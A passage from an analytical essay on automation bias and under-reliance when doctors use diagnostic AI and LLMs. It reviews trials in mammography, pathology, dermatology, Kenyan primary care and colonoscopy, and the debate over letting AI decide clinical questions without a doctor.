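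Doctors also encounter false marks more often than missed disease. Kim and colleagues consider aneurysm software with a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%, used in a population where 2% have an aneurysm. In 1,000 people, it would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag about 162, so nine flags in ten would be false. Doctors who use such a product soon learn to dismiss its marks. Experiments in which half of the marks are real may therefore exaggerate commission errors. But the software would miss an aneurysm in only about two of the 820 people it didn't flag, and a doctor could use it for months without learning of a miss. Experiments with many missed cancers may therefore understate omission errors.

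Overall results can improve even when the switch rate is high. In the earlier screening example, the radiologist and the software each miss 20 of 100 cancers. If their errors are independent, she would find 16 of the 20 cancers that the software misses. At a switch rate of a third, she would lose about five of these. But the software would also mark 16 of the 20 cancers that she would have missed, so she would find more cancers overall if she accepted more than a third of those marks.

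Studies with real products are consistent with this. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and had a higher AUROC when they used an approved AI system than when they didn't. According to RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, the 12 radiologists spent more time on regions containing lesions when they used the AI, but there was no evidence of a change in their average sensitivity or specificity. As with older CAD, such averages could hide worse performance on cancers the AI missed.

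Omission errors in screening should eventually appear as interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. For the large Swedish trial mentioned earlier, Sánchez reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women when radiologists used AI and 1.76 with standard double reading. That is good evidence against a large net harm in that programme. We can't tell from these rates how many cancers radiologists missed with AI but would have found without it, because the additional cancers they found with its help would offset those misses.

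Sánchez searched four medical databases up to August 2026 and considers the evidence for automation bias preliminary, because it comes from single experiments with small samples or artificially frequent errors. He adds that researchers usually make trials large enough to detect a benefit but seldom large enough to detect a harm. The lung pathology study comes closest to a realistic error rate, but its switch rate is based on 34 readings.

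The switch rate also leaves out doctors who are already wrong when the AI agrees with them, though its agreement may stop them from looking again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* gives some idea of what happens. Radiology residents rated mammograms, saw the AI's output and could then revise their rating and their confidence in it. They changed ratings for mixed reasons, sometimes because the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

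## Wrong advice from language models, and whether doctors learn from it

The image tools in these experiments gave a radiologist a mark, a score or a category. An LLM also gives reasons. Suppose a man comes to an emergency department with sudden chest pain and breathlessness, two days after a long flight. His doctor asks an LLM, which suggests a blood clot in the lung and cites the flight, the fast pulse and the clear chest X-ray. She checks all three against the record and finds them correct. But the man has a tear in the wall of his aorta, the body's main artery, and blood thinners, the usual treatment for a clot, could kill him. The LLM's answer left out the finding that pointed to the tear, a difference in blood pressure between his arms.

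A radiologist can check a mark by looking at the marked spot, but an LLM's argument is harder to check because its conclusion can be wrong even if every fact in it is true. The doctor would have to find out how often patients without a clot have the same three findings, and whether the record contains anything the argument omits, which is most of the work of making the diagnosis herself.

### Fluency as a sign of competence

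A colleague who isn't sure of a diagnosis usually hesitates or says so, which helps a doctor decide how far to trust him. An LLM's prose is a poorer guide because, as *Complementary Vulnerabilities* points out, a confidently stated wrong answer or an invented reference reads much like a correct one. If wrong answers are as fluent as right ones, fluency has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not make the doctor any surer that an answer is right.

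Francesco Branda, a researcher at the Campus Bio-Medico in Rome, told the news agency LaPresse that people take fluency as a sign of competence, both in machines and in each other. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a qualitative study of trainee GPs in Germany, some participants described fluent, plausible answers as persuasive. Three recalled a case in which an LLM's output might have strongly influenced them.

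These are opinions and recollections. Sánchez found no study that directly tested whether fluent wording makes automation bias more likely. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* cites viewpoint papers and surveys for similar warnings about trainees.

Bokov and colleagues cite a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which LLM-written explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors. At NYU Langone Health, residents edited a smaller share of AI-written hospital summaries than of physician-written ones, yet senior doctors found more mistakes in the AI-written summaries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The residents may have left AI-written summaries unedited because the text read well, or because checking it against the record takes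 time.

An LLM can also cite sources, which look like independent support for its answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw an LLM's answer with its cited sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could revise their first answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

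| Before the physician saw the LLM's answer | At least one source seemed to support the LLM | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, LLM right | 93 of 121 errors corrected | 17 of 50 errors corrected |
| Physician right, LLM wrong | 15 of 23 right answers lost | 2 of 25 right answers lost |

The switch rate in the bottom row is 17 out of 48, or 35%, the same as in the lung pathology study. But for nearly all of the lost answers, the physician thought a source supported the LLM.

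The physicians still had good reason to give the LLM more weight when a source seemed to support it, even though they got some answers wrong as a result. In decisions where only one of the two, physician or LLM, was right, the LLM was right 84% of the time (121 of 144) when a source seemed to support it and 67% of the time (50 of 75) when none did.

It is also unclear whether the sources persuaded the physicians. Chanda and colleagues told physicians to judge the sources separately from the answer, but a physician who was already starting to agree with the LLM's answer may have judged its sources more favorably. To rule this out, researchers would have to randomly assign which answers came with convincing sources.

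### A trial with planted errors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues deliberately put errors into an LLM's advice. Their trial ran from June to August 2025 and appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2026. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using LLMs and evaluating their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

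For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained errors. The trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones trained doctors should be able to identify.

In *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then chose one and proposed next steps. Each part counted toward the main score, and the markers did not know which group a physician belonged to.

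| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages include the three vignettes for which both groups received sound advice. If the groups scored equally well on those, the whole difference came from the other three, where it was about 28 points on the reasoning score. Some physicians never consulted the LLM, so the effect on those who read a planted error was probably larger.

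GPT-4o is now an old model, but that matters little here because the researchers chose the errors. A newer model would probably be wrong less often, but the trial doesn't show whether doctors would be better at catching its remaining mistakes.

The trial's main weakness is that no physicians worked without AI. If those given wrong advice would have scored 85% alone on the three altered vignettes, the advice lowered their score by 28 points. If they would have scored 57% alone, it did no harm, and the gap between the groups reflects only how much correct advice helped the other group. The true effect is probably in between. The 60-point drop in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues has the same problem.

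Qazi's trial therefore can't show how many correct diagnoses the errors overturned, or whether these physicians would have done better without ChatGPT. Other evidence makes some harm likely. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study in which wrong AI advice lowered health professionals' accuracy to significantly below the unaided level.

The trial also doesn't show how often doctors adopt an LLM's errors in ordinary consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which some doctors had help from an LLM-based system called PreA. A classifier could not reliably tell their notes from those of doctors without it, and the two groups did not differ significantly in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This is good evidence that doctors weren't copying the LLM wholesale, but it would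 not reveal a few adopted errors among many notes. It also would not reveal copying if PreA mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway.

### Automation bias or ordinary misinformation?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that Qazi's trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information rather than an effect of automation, since doctors also do worse when a colleague gives them a wrong diagnosis.

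Earlier research partly supports this objection. Gaube and colleagues found no significant difference between wrong advice labelled as an AI's and the same advice labelled as a radiologist's. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes a study in which physicians accepted correct diagnostic suggestions more readily than they rejected incorrect ones, which fits a general tendency to accept suggested diagnoses.

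The physicians in the trial also did not know that someone had altered ChatGPT's advice. If they had found ChatGPT reliable on similar cases, relying heavily on its advice could have been reasonable, in which case it was not automation bias.

The best reply is that automation bias also includes discounting evidence against the advice. The errors were meant to be ones a trained doctor could identify, so a physician who accepted one had evidence against it in front of her. But this holds only if she would have understood that evidence on her own, and no physician in the trial worked alone.

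The objection seems right about the label. The trial shows that the quality of an LLM's advice affects diagnoses a great deal, even among doctors with training, but it doesn't show that they defer to a machine more than they would to a person. There is still good reason to worry about LLM errors, whatever the label. An LLM can give the same wrong answer to every doctor who describes a similar patient, whereas a colleague's mistake affects only the few cases he comments on.

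An experiment could settle the question by giving the same vignettes to four groups of doctors:

- one with no advice
- one with a wrong diagnosis and reasons for it, attributed to an LLM
- one with the same text, attributed to a colleague
- one with the same wrong diagnosis and no reasons, attributed to an LLM

The difference between the first two groups would measure the harm done by the LLM's advice. If Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right, the second and third groups should do equally badly. If the argument itself persuades doctors, the fourth group should do better than the second. To find out whether doctors give the advice too much weight, the researchers would also have to tell the doctors how often the adviser is right.

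This experiment would need many more doctors than Qazi's trial. The plan for that trial, listed in the AEA RCT Registry, was to have 25 doctors in each group, enough to detect a gap of 8 points. The effect of the label is probably smaller, given what Gaube and colleagues found. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many doctors, or about 100 in each group.

### Does experience protect doctors?

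Branda and the epidemiologist Massimo Ciccozzi discussed Qazi's trial in a letter to *NEJM AI*. They say doctors with more than ten years' experience were more vulnerable to the wrong advice than their younger colleagues, according to LaPresse. Branda adds that AI training can make matters worse by giving doctors a false sense of competence. The trial can't support the claim about training, because every physician in it had been trained.

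Imaging studies found the reverse. Very experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions less often than beginners in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and showed no sign of being misled in the aneurysm study. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also cites evidence that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often. Even Qazi's team expected less experienced doctors to show more automation bias when it planned a follow-up trial of warnings (protocol by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

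The first trial was too small to overturn this. Each group had 22 physicians, so even if half of them had more than ten years' experience, the trial compared only 11 experienced physicians given sound advice with 11 given flawed advice. The preprint's 95% confidence interval for the 14-point loss runs from 8.3 to 19.7, a margin of 5.7 points either way. Comparing the losses of two halves of the sample doubles that margin to about 11 points. The experienced physicians would have had to lose roughly 11 points more than the others for chance to be an unlikely explanation. If they made up less than half of the sample, the difference would have to be larger.

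The two sets of findings could also both be true. In the mammography study, experience meant years of reading mammograms, the same task the experiment tested. Ten years in general practice may give a doctor little experience with the diseases in six vignettes.

Experienced doctors also have more correct answers to lose, so a larger drop in their accuracy doesn't by itself show that experience makes doctors easier to mislead. Suppose that, without advice, experienced doctors would get 80% of the altered cases right and beginners would get 50%. If wrong advice overturns a third of the correct answers in each group, accuracy falls by 27 points for the experienced doctors and 17 points for the beginners.

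Medical students have the least experience of all. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) studied 185 second-year students. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, each student ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted an AI chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. The students who had done worst at first gained the most, no doubt partly because they had the most room to improve.

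Students whose accuracy rose or fell rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not appear to distinguish reliably between helpful and harmful influence, but the ratings are weak evidence for this. A student who changed her ranking will naturally say that the AI influenced her, and her rating of how much it did so doesn't show whether she thought the change was for the better. The study also had no group that ranked the diagnoses twice without the chatbot, so some of the 26 might have done worse on a second attempt even without it.

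### Learning from what happens to patients

A doctor who follows wrong advice might still learn from the results. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two experiments about treatment rather than diagnosis. They recruited 241 physicians online and analysed data from the 223 who passed attention checks.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but the labels did not predict who would benefit from it. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and learned immediately whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it.

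Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient, from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it, which gives 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| Experiment | AI's label | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (105 physicians) | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
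| First | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second (118 physicians) | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians gave the drug more often to the "high sensitivity" patients and thought it worked better in those patients. In the second experiment, they also thought a useless drug worked.

The physicians' own decisions helped to hide the error. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the other 30. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 of the first 30 would recover and 14 of the others. This difference made the AI's labels look correct, but it arose only because more of the "high sensitivity" patients had received the drug. To discover that the labels were wrong, a physician had to look only at treated patients, who recovered 70% of the time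 in both groups.

In the second experiment, treating selectively could not change how many patients recovered, but it did change the evidence the physician saw. She gave the drug to about 23 "high sensitivity" patients and saw about 16 of them recover, which looks like a success. She left only six or seven patients with that label untreated, so she had little evidence that they recovered just as often without the drug. In both experiments, the average rating for "high sensitivity" patients was close to 70, the recovery rate with the drug. Many physicians may have judged the drug by that rate without subtracting the recoveries that would have happened anyway.

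Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been reasonable at first, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease or the drug and probably assumed that someone had validated the AI. That reasoning is weaker for the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 results. The task was also much simpler than real practice, where doctors know their patients' histories and can draw on years of training.

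The results don't show a special deference to machines either. An earlier version of the study, with members of the public, produced the same pattern without explicitly attributing the classification to an AI. In the first experiment with physicians, neither their general attitudes to AI nor their views of this AI's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug.

There is a little evidence that doctors are also slow to learn from wrong diagnostic suggestions. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes an experiment that varied the order in which physicians saw correct and incorrect suggestions. The order did not affect whether they accepted later suggestions.

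A doctor can miss an AI's diagnostic errors by testing selectively. If she orders biopsies mainly for patients the AI flags, most of the cancers she finds will be in flagged patients, even if the AI flags people at random. To notice that the flags were random, she would have to compare how often biopsies found cancer in flagged and unflagged patients, and she may have biopsied too few unflagged patients to tell.

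## Under-reliance, and whether doctors with AI do better in practice

A doctor who worries about being misled could make her own diagnosis and never let the AI change it. Wrong advice would then never make her abandon a correct diagnosis, but she would also keep every mistake that the AI could have corrected.

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. Clinicians can therefore fall short by over-relying on wrong advice or under-relying on correct advice.

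| | Doctor follows the AI | Doctor does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| AI wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

When a doctor decides, she doesn't know which row of the table her case belongs in. She may have good reasons to reject advice that turns out to be right, so one case of under-reliance doesn't show that she judged badly. The table is more useful for counting cases across many patients.

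### What a rule of distrust costs

Suppose a doctor working alone would diagnose 800 of 1,000 patients correctly, the AI is right about 900, and their errors are independent.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right alone | 720 | 80 |
| Doctor wrong alone | 180 | 20 |

If the doctor never follows the AI, she misdiagnoses 200 patients, including 180 whom the AI diagnosed correctly. If she always follows it, she misdiagnoses 100, including 80 she would have diagnosed correctly on her own.

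Real doctors do something in between. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians abandoned about a third of their right answers when the LLM was wrong and corrected about two-thirds of their wrong answers when it was right. At those rates, the doctor in the example abandons 27 right answers because of bad advice and keeps 60 wrong ones despite good advice, so under-reliance causes more than twice as many of her errors as automation bias does.

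The lung pathology study shows a much larger imbalance. Pathologists switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one 12 times when the AI's prediction was wrong. But they were still wrong in about 437 of the 5,264 readings they made with the AI's help, and in about 340 of those the correct diagnosis was on the screen.

Always ignoring the AI leads to more mistakes than always obeying it only if the AI is more accurate than the doctor. In the example, only the AI is right in 180 cases and only the doctor is right in 80. That difference of 100 equals the difference between their totals of 900 and 800 correct diagnoses, and the two would match however much the errors overlapped. A doctor who is right 80% of the time would do better to ignore an AI that is right 70% of the time than to obey it, even though the AI is usually right. This comparison counts every mistake equally, but a missed cancer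 is usually worse than a false alarm.

### Doctors who keep their own answer

The result people most often cite as a sign of under-reliance is almost three years old. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The vignettes were based on real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have been trained on them.

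Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, and its adjusted advantage over physicians without it was 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

The trial didn't measure whether the physicians saw the right answers and rejected them, and as Sánchez points out, nobody has tested the explanations that Goh's team proposed. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts and gave GPT-4 each case along with the questions, while the physicians had no training and typed whatever they liked. A physician who asked GPT-4 one narrow question may never have received the better answer, in which case she didn't under-rely on it. GPT-4's own score also comes from only three runs through six vignettes,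 which is why its interval is wide.

Clinicians did score higher with AI in the later trial by Everett and colleagues, where a customised system set out its own analysis of each case. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) measured how closely primary care physicians' plans for 200 written scenarios followed clinical guidelines. Adherence rose from 50.5% before they saw an AI's recommendation to 70.0% afterwards. A quarter of the plans moved up a grade and 3% moved down. The physicians left their plans unchanged in 22.1% of ordinary clinic cases but only 7.5% of specialist ones, so they kept to their own judgement more often where they had more experience. Some of the improvement might have come simply from taking a second look.

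### The same result under two names

None of these studies can separate distrust of AI from doubts about a particular answer. *AI Adoption by Human Experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) separated the two by attributing the same evidence to different sources. The researchers recruited 372 Danish GPs from more than a fifth of the country's clinics. Each GP read six vignettes of patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection, estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative result and estimated again. The result came from a dipstick, the strip of test paper GPs use every week, for some and from an AI tool that predicted what a laboratory culture would show for others. The AI tool was hypothetical, and the researchers asked the GPs to assume it had clinical approval.

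Both groups read that the result had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.80/0.40, or 2, for a positive result and 0.20/0.60, or 1/3, for a negative one. The negative result is stronger evidence because it divides the odds by three, while a positive result doubles them.

The GPs moved their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and 41% less after an AI result. The researchers' estimates of how strongly the GPs responded imply the following averages for a patient whose probability of infection starts at 50%:

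| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 67% | 25% |
| GPs who saw a dipstick result | 68% | 23% |
| GPs who saw an AI result | 65% | 35% |

With the dipstick, the GPs revised their estimates about as much as Bayes' rule requires, whether the result was positive or negative. With the AI, they gave a positive result nearly its full weight, but a negative result only about half. Huang and colleagues suggest that doctors learn a rule of thumb that a negative dipstick result rules out infection, but have no such rule for the AI.

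The averages also combine two groups of GPs who responded differently to the AI. About a third (34.1%) changed their estimates by less than three points in most of the AI vignettes, compared with 6.7% of GPs who saw dipstick results. The rest responded to a positive AI result as strongly as their colleagues did to a positive dipstick, but still gave too little weight to a negative AI result.

This affected treatment. GPs who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to change their minds after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick (p = 0.037). The experiment shows that GPs gave less weight to the AI result than to equally strong evidence from a dipstick, but it can't show which prescriptions were mistakes because the vignettes had no true answer.

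The GPs may have had good reason to rely less on the AI than on the dipstick. A stated accuracy of 80% is easier to believe for a test they have used for years than for new software, and the history of Epic's sepsis model gives doctors some reason for caution. Huang and colleagues reply that the AI should have looked like an improvement, because the GPs' own estimates of the dipstick's sensitivity and specificity averaged 76% and 50%, below the figures in the experiment. This shows that the GPs didn't overrate the dipstick, but not that they believed the figures for the AI. GPs who ignored the AI tended to write that they distrusted it or couldn't see how it worked, while those who used it tended to mention its accuracy or the extra data behind it.

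None of them mentioned legal liability. Denmark compensates injured patients without blaming individual doctors, so doctors there largely lack the fear of jurors that might push an American radiologist to agree with the software.

In a second part of the experiment, the same GPs saw an AI result and a dipstick result that always agreed. Some GPs read that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. If it had done so properly, the dipstick added no information, yet these GPs changed their estimates as much as those who read that the two results were separate. Among low-risk patients, adding a redundant positive dipstick to a positive AI result nearly doubled antibiotic prescriptions.

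If a patient has a 20% probability of infection, a positive AI result raises it to 33%. The dipstick in this part had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 50%, so a doctor who counts a positive dipstick as independent evidence multiplies the odds by another 1.4 to get 41%. The GPs gave too little weight to the AI's result alone and too much to its agreement with a test it had already used. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found the same two mistakes among radiologists, who gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew.

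### Results with real patients

Patients may still do better when doctors have AI, even though doctors make mistakes with it in experiments. The best evidence comes from MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial mentioned earlier. The trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to screening with AI or to standard double reading, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

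The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
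| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sánchez reports a 44.2% reduction in reading workload. Standard practice takes 200 readings for every 100 women, so the AI group needed about 112.

The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would become more common with AI, and they didn't. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, and the confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18 stayed below the limit of 1.20 the researchers had set in advance.

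The higher sensitivity is harder to interpret, because sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2, which could be chance, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next round. Finding them early may save lives, or it may mean treating some cancers that would never have caused illness. MASAI did not measure breast cancer deaths or such overdiagnosis. It is mildly reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

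MASAI compared two whole procedures, so its results include any harm from automation bias or under-reliance. One radiologist using AI, with a second radiologist for the riskiest scans, did at least as well as two radiologists without AI.

A similar study in Kenya tested an LLM, with less clear results. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covered 16 clinics where clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, see most patients. The study randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without a tool called AI Consult, which used GPT-4o to check the officer's notes in the background and displayed a green, yellow or red signal. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes an officer who thought a baby with a fever and stuffy nose had a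 cold. A yellow box appeared with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was raised. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

Kenyan family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the AI as without it, and the odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high. But treatment failure within 14 days, such as unresolved symptoms or death, affected similar shares of patients, 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) with the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

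After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the clinics contributed very unevenly to the two groups; one supplied 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other. Michigan Public reports the result as a 23% decrease in failures. This is easy to misread because the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the AI.

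Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference. That is a fair explanation, but another is that the reviewers judged what officers had written, and a tool that checks notes may improve the notes more than the care. The trial found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in starting treatment for high blood pressure, although some of those comparisons were small.

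The Kenyan trial also gives rare evidence of under-reliance. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's choice unjustified in 716 cases. Officers ignored the advice in only 232, so in at least 484 of the unjustified cases they had followed some or all of it. An officer seeing five or six patients an hour may not have had time to do everything the alert suggested.

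Following more of the advice would have carried some risk. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study in 16 Kenyan clinics in which an LLM made an actively harmful recommendation in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the recommendation in 59% of those cases, though follow-up confirmed no harm to patients. The officers in the trial fully or partly adopted 77% of advice that was mostly sound. The two figures come from different samples, but clinicians seem to have been only somewhat better than chance at telling good advice from bad.

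### When a team beats both its members

In the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, Rajiva Gupta, a physician in India, cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians without it. Fewer than half of the human-AI teams did what many researchers had hoped and outperformed both the clinician and the AI working alone.

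The example with 1,000 patients shows why this is hard. The doctor who accepts a third of the AI's wrong advice and two-thirds of its valid corrections makes 893 correct diagnoses, well above the 800 she makes alone but slightly below the AI's 900. To beat the AI, she would have to accept more than 70% of its valid corrections without accepting more of its mistakes.

This becomes harder as the AI gets more accurate. If the AI were right about 970 patients, she would have to accept about 92% of its valid corrections, because it would make so few mistakes for her to catch.

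If the law or common sense requires a doctor to decide, a hospital should compare doctors who use AI with doctors who don't. Doctors usually do better with AI. The AI's score on its own matters only if the hospital would let it act without a doctor.

### Does relying on AI erode skill?

A doctor can overrule the AI only if she can still diagnose without it. Most of the direct evidence on whether doctors lose that ability comes from colonoscopy. Studies of colonoscopy usually measure the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one precancerous growth. In one randomised trial, AI that marks possible growths raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

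Sánchez describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies that nineteen experienced doctors at four centres performed without AI. Some took place in the three months before each centre introduced AI, and the rest in the three months after.

| | Examinations without AI | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After AI arrived | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

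The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the AI caused the fall, about six in every 100 patients had a growth that the doctor missed but would previously have found.

But nobody assigned patients at random to the earlier or later period. Once a centre has AI, its doctors may use it for the patients they consider most likely to have growths, which would lower the detection rate among the rest even if the doctors were just as skilled. A change in season or referrals could also lower the rate. Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have lost attention rather than skill. A doctor used to waiting for a mark on the screen may look less hard when no mark can appear, and might recover within weeks of working without AI. We can't distinguish these explanations with three months of data.

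By contrast, a 2026 Norwegian study of 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies found no significant change, for better or worse, in how the doctors performed without AI, according to the Hungarian site Life.hu. If half the examinations came before the AI was introduced and half after, and the detection rate was near the Polish level, chance alone would shift the difference by about 2.5 points either way, so a six-point fall should have been visible.

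But that calculation treats the examinations as independent, and 13 doctors is a small sample. If one or two improved for unrelated reasons, they could hide a decline among the others. Doctors also use the software differently, and one group may have kept searching the whole screen while the other waited for the software's marks. Finding no significant change in one group therefore doesn't refute a decline in another. Together, the two studies make it hard to claim either that loss of skill is inevitable or that it isn't a risk. Neither covered diagnosis from a written case, or doctors who had trained with AI from the start and might never acquire the skill.

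### The case for AI acting alone

In August 2026 *JAMA* published an article by the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel. As EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* summarises it, they argue that AI already outperforms physicians at diagnosing, prescribing and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors lose skill. In their view, keeping a doctor involved may then make results worse, because AI alone could outperform doctors with or without it.

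Two of the three people making this argument have built careers investing in or running technology companies, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives. A doctor who makes the final decision improves on the AI only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces. In the lung pathology study, pathologists introduced more than they corrected, and giving them the final decision instead of the AI led to six fewer correct diagnoses in every 100.

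The weakest part of the case is the step from test results to patients. Goh and colleagues warned that their results don't support using LLMs for diagnosis without a physician's oversight. Clinicians had selected and summarised the facts in the study's vignettes, so GPT-4 "alone" depended on doctors' work. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* argues further that benchmarks supply a complete history, whereas a real patient may be frightened and unable to say what is wrong, and someone has to decide what to ask and when to stop. A plausible answer that ends the questioning too soon can be more dangerous than an obviously wrong one.

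When AI acts alone, the first three assumptions must still hold, and fewer people can notice if they fail. The pathologists would have been more useful if the software had started to analyse the wrong patient's slides. Accuracy tests leave out such faults, so they understate what doctors contribute, though how much is unknown. GPs failed to notice the QRISK2 error for years, which suggests that doctors aren't a dependable safeguard.

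Most of the public replies made a different argument. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, answered that medicine is more than a collection of tasks and also needs human judgement and intuition. That may be a good reason to keep doctors, but it doesn't show that a doctor should make the final decision on whether a scan contains a tumour. In a Sermo survey of physicians, which EMARKETER also reports, 99% said physicians should retain final authority over AI recommendations, and none wanted AI to manage routine decisions without oversight. This shows how strongly doctors would resist the change, but their own jobs are at stake, so it is weak evidence about what is best for patients.

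Gupta accepts that AI is capable but doesn't think it is generally ready to work unsupervised. He favours limited autonomy within boundaries that clinicians set, as with UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025. UpDoc tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Their clinicians choose the targets and limits, and the system can withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help. The diabetic eye-screening system described earlier already works alone.

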